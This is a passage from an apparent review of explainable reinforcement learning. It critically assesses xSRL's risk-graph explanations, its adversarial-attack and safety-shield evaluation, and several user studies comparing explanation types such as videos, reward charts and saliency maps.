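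Removing hidden units is a cruder test. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) reports that some agents playing Pong relied on as few as one to three of the 64 units in one layer. Removing the active units reduced play to a random level in four games. This confirms that the agents needed those units, but with so few active, removing them cuts off almost all information to the later layers, so the agent would probably fail whatever the units represented.

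### xSRL: using an explanation to find safety weaknesses

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combine a policy graph with estimates of risk and reward. They tested both the fidelity of their explanations and how well people understood them. In their main task, a simulated agent must navigate to a goal without hitting obstacles.

The method trains two additional networks, called critics. One estimates the reward the agent will collect after an action, and the other estimates the future cost of safety violations. xSRL averages these values over the states in each node of the graph, so a developer can see where the agent is at risk. It then works as follows:

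1. Record 500 runs, build the graph and find the states with the highest estimated risk.
2. Run the agent again, but replace some of its actions in those states with harmful ones.
3. Compare the graphs with and without the attack to see where the agent fails.
4. Add a shield that switches to a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

The agent's safety fell by about 72% when half of the targeted decisions were attacked. Patching the agent with a safety policy greatly reduced the damage. Such an attack shows where bad actions are dangerous, but the agent might never choose those actions itself. The shield also relies on a learned estimate of risk, unlike shields that a model checker computes from known probabilities.

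The fidelity test covered about 2,000 steps per agent. AdvExRL and RRL-MF, two of the protected agents, have a separate safety policy, while SQRL learns safety and the task together.

| Agent | Actions the graph predicted | Error in risk | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Unprotected, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
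| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

For every protected agent, the graph predicted only about a third of the actions. The paper's introduction reports errors of less than 33.5% in risk estimates, but its table shows larger errors for four of the five agents.

For the user study, the team divided 270 people into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three protected agents and one of three types of explanation. Participants predicted what the protected agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered the same questions about an unprotected agent under attack and chose which of the two agents was safer. The last column below is an average over the three protected agents.

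| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agent | Correct, protected agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with risk and reward (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The evidence is weak for Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that the combined explanation was the most effective. Adding risk and reward to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents. For protected ones, the gain was 3.7 percentage points, or about 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be due to chance. People with the graph alone were also slightly better at choosing the safer agent. The advantage of the graph over values for single states is clearer, at least for unprotected agents.

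A separate table in the paper reports 78.9% correct for xSRL on one agent, RRL-MF, compared with 40.2% for the graph alone. The 40.2% is probably a misprint, because the graph's reported average of 73.7% would require 67.8% for this agent.

The study had no control group that answered the questions without an explanation. All the participants had also watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack and succeeding with protection, and some may have based their answers on those. The study therefore can't show how much the explanations helped. It does show that higher fidelity doesn't always come with better comprehension. The graph predicted the actions of unprotected agents more often, but participants answered more questions correctly about protected ones.

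The researchers patched the agents themselves, so it also remains unknown whether other developers could use xSRL to find and repair a fault.

### When people like an explanation that does not help

User studies are uncommon in this field. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers.

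Their own study tested whether people could work out an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each, so every type received 400 answers. Guessing would give 25% correct.

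| Explanation | Correct | Participants' rating of their understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although the sentence barely helped them. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers with this explanation, but only about 28% of those answers were correct. With the video, more confident answers were generally more accurate. People rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. Most of the chart's advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.

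With saliency maps, people's most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those that mattered to the network. The maps may still be useful for other purposes, since they explain the next action, whereas the question was about long-term goals.

Several participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the study had no attention checks after the start. Even so, Towers and colleagues describe two earlier studies with different tasks that found the same combination of high confidence and poor performance. One of them tested counterfactual images.

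Their results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave explanations based on cause-and-effect graphs an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability, apparently out of 5. These ratings show that people liked the explanations, but not that the explanations helped them predict the agents' behavior better.

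People may also need to choose which behaviour they see. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS summaries with a system that lets users search for particular behaviour. Four participants who used summaries had trouble confirming or ruling out their ideas about the agent. One of them said that even 100 videos would not help, because they kept showing the same behaviour. The study was small, with eight participants in one group and about five in the other.

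A study needs to compare people with and without an explanation to measure its benefit. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised comparison of 37 people who received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 who did not. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predict the agent's next move before and after seeing an explanation.

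No user study of provable policy explanations appears to have been published, although a dedicated search might find one. Bassan and colleagues' comparison with LIME and SHAP did not involve users. It is therefore unknown whether people would find a proved list of features more useful than a short video.
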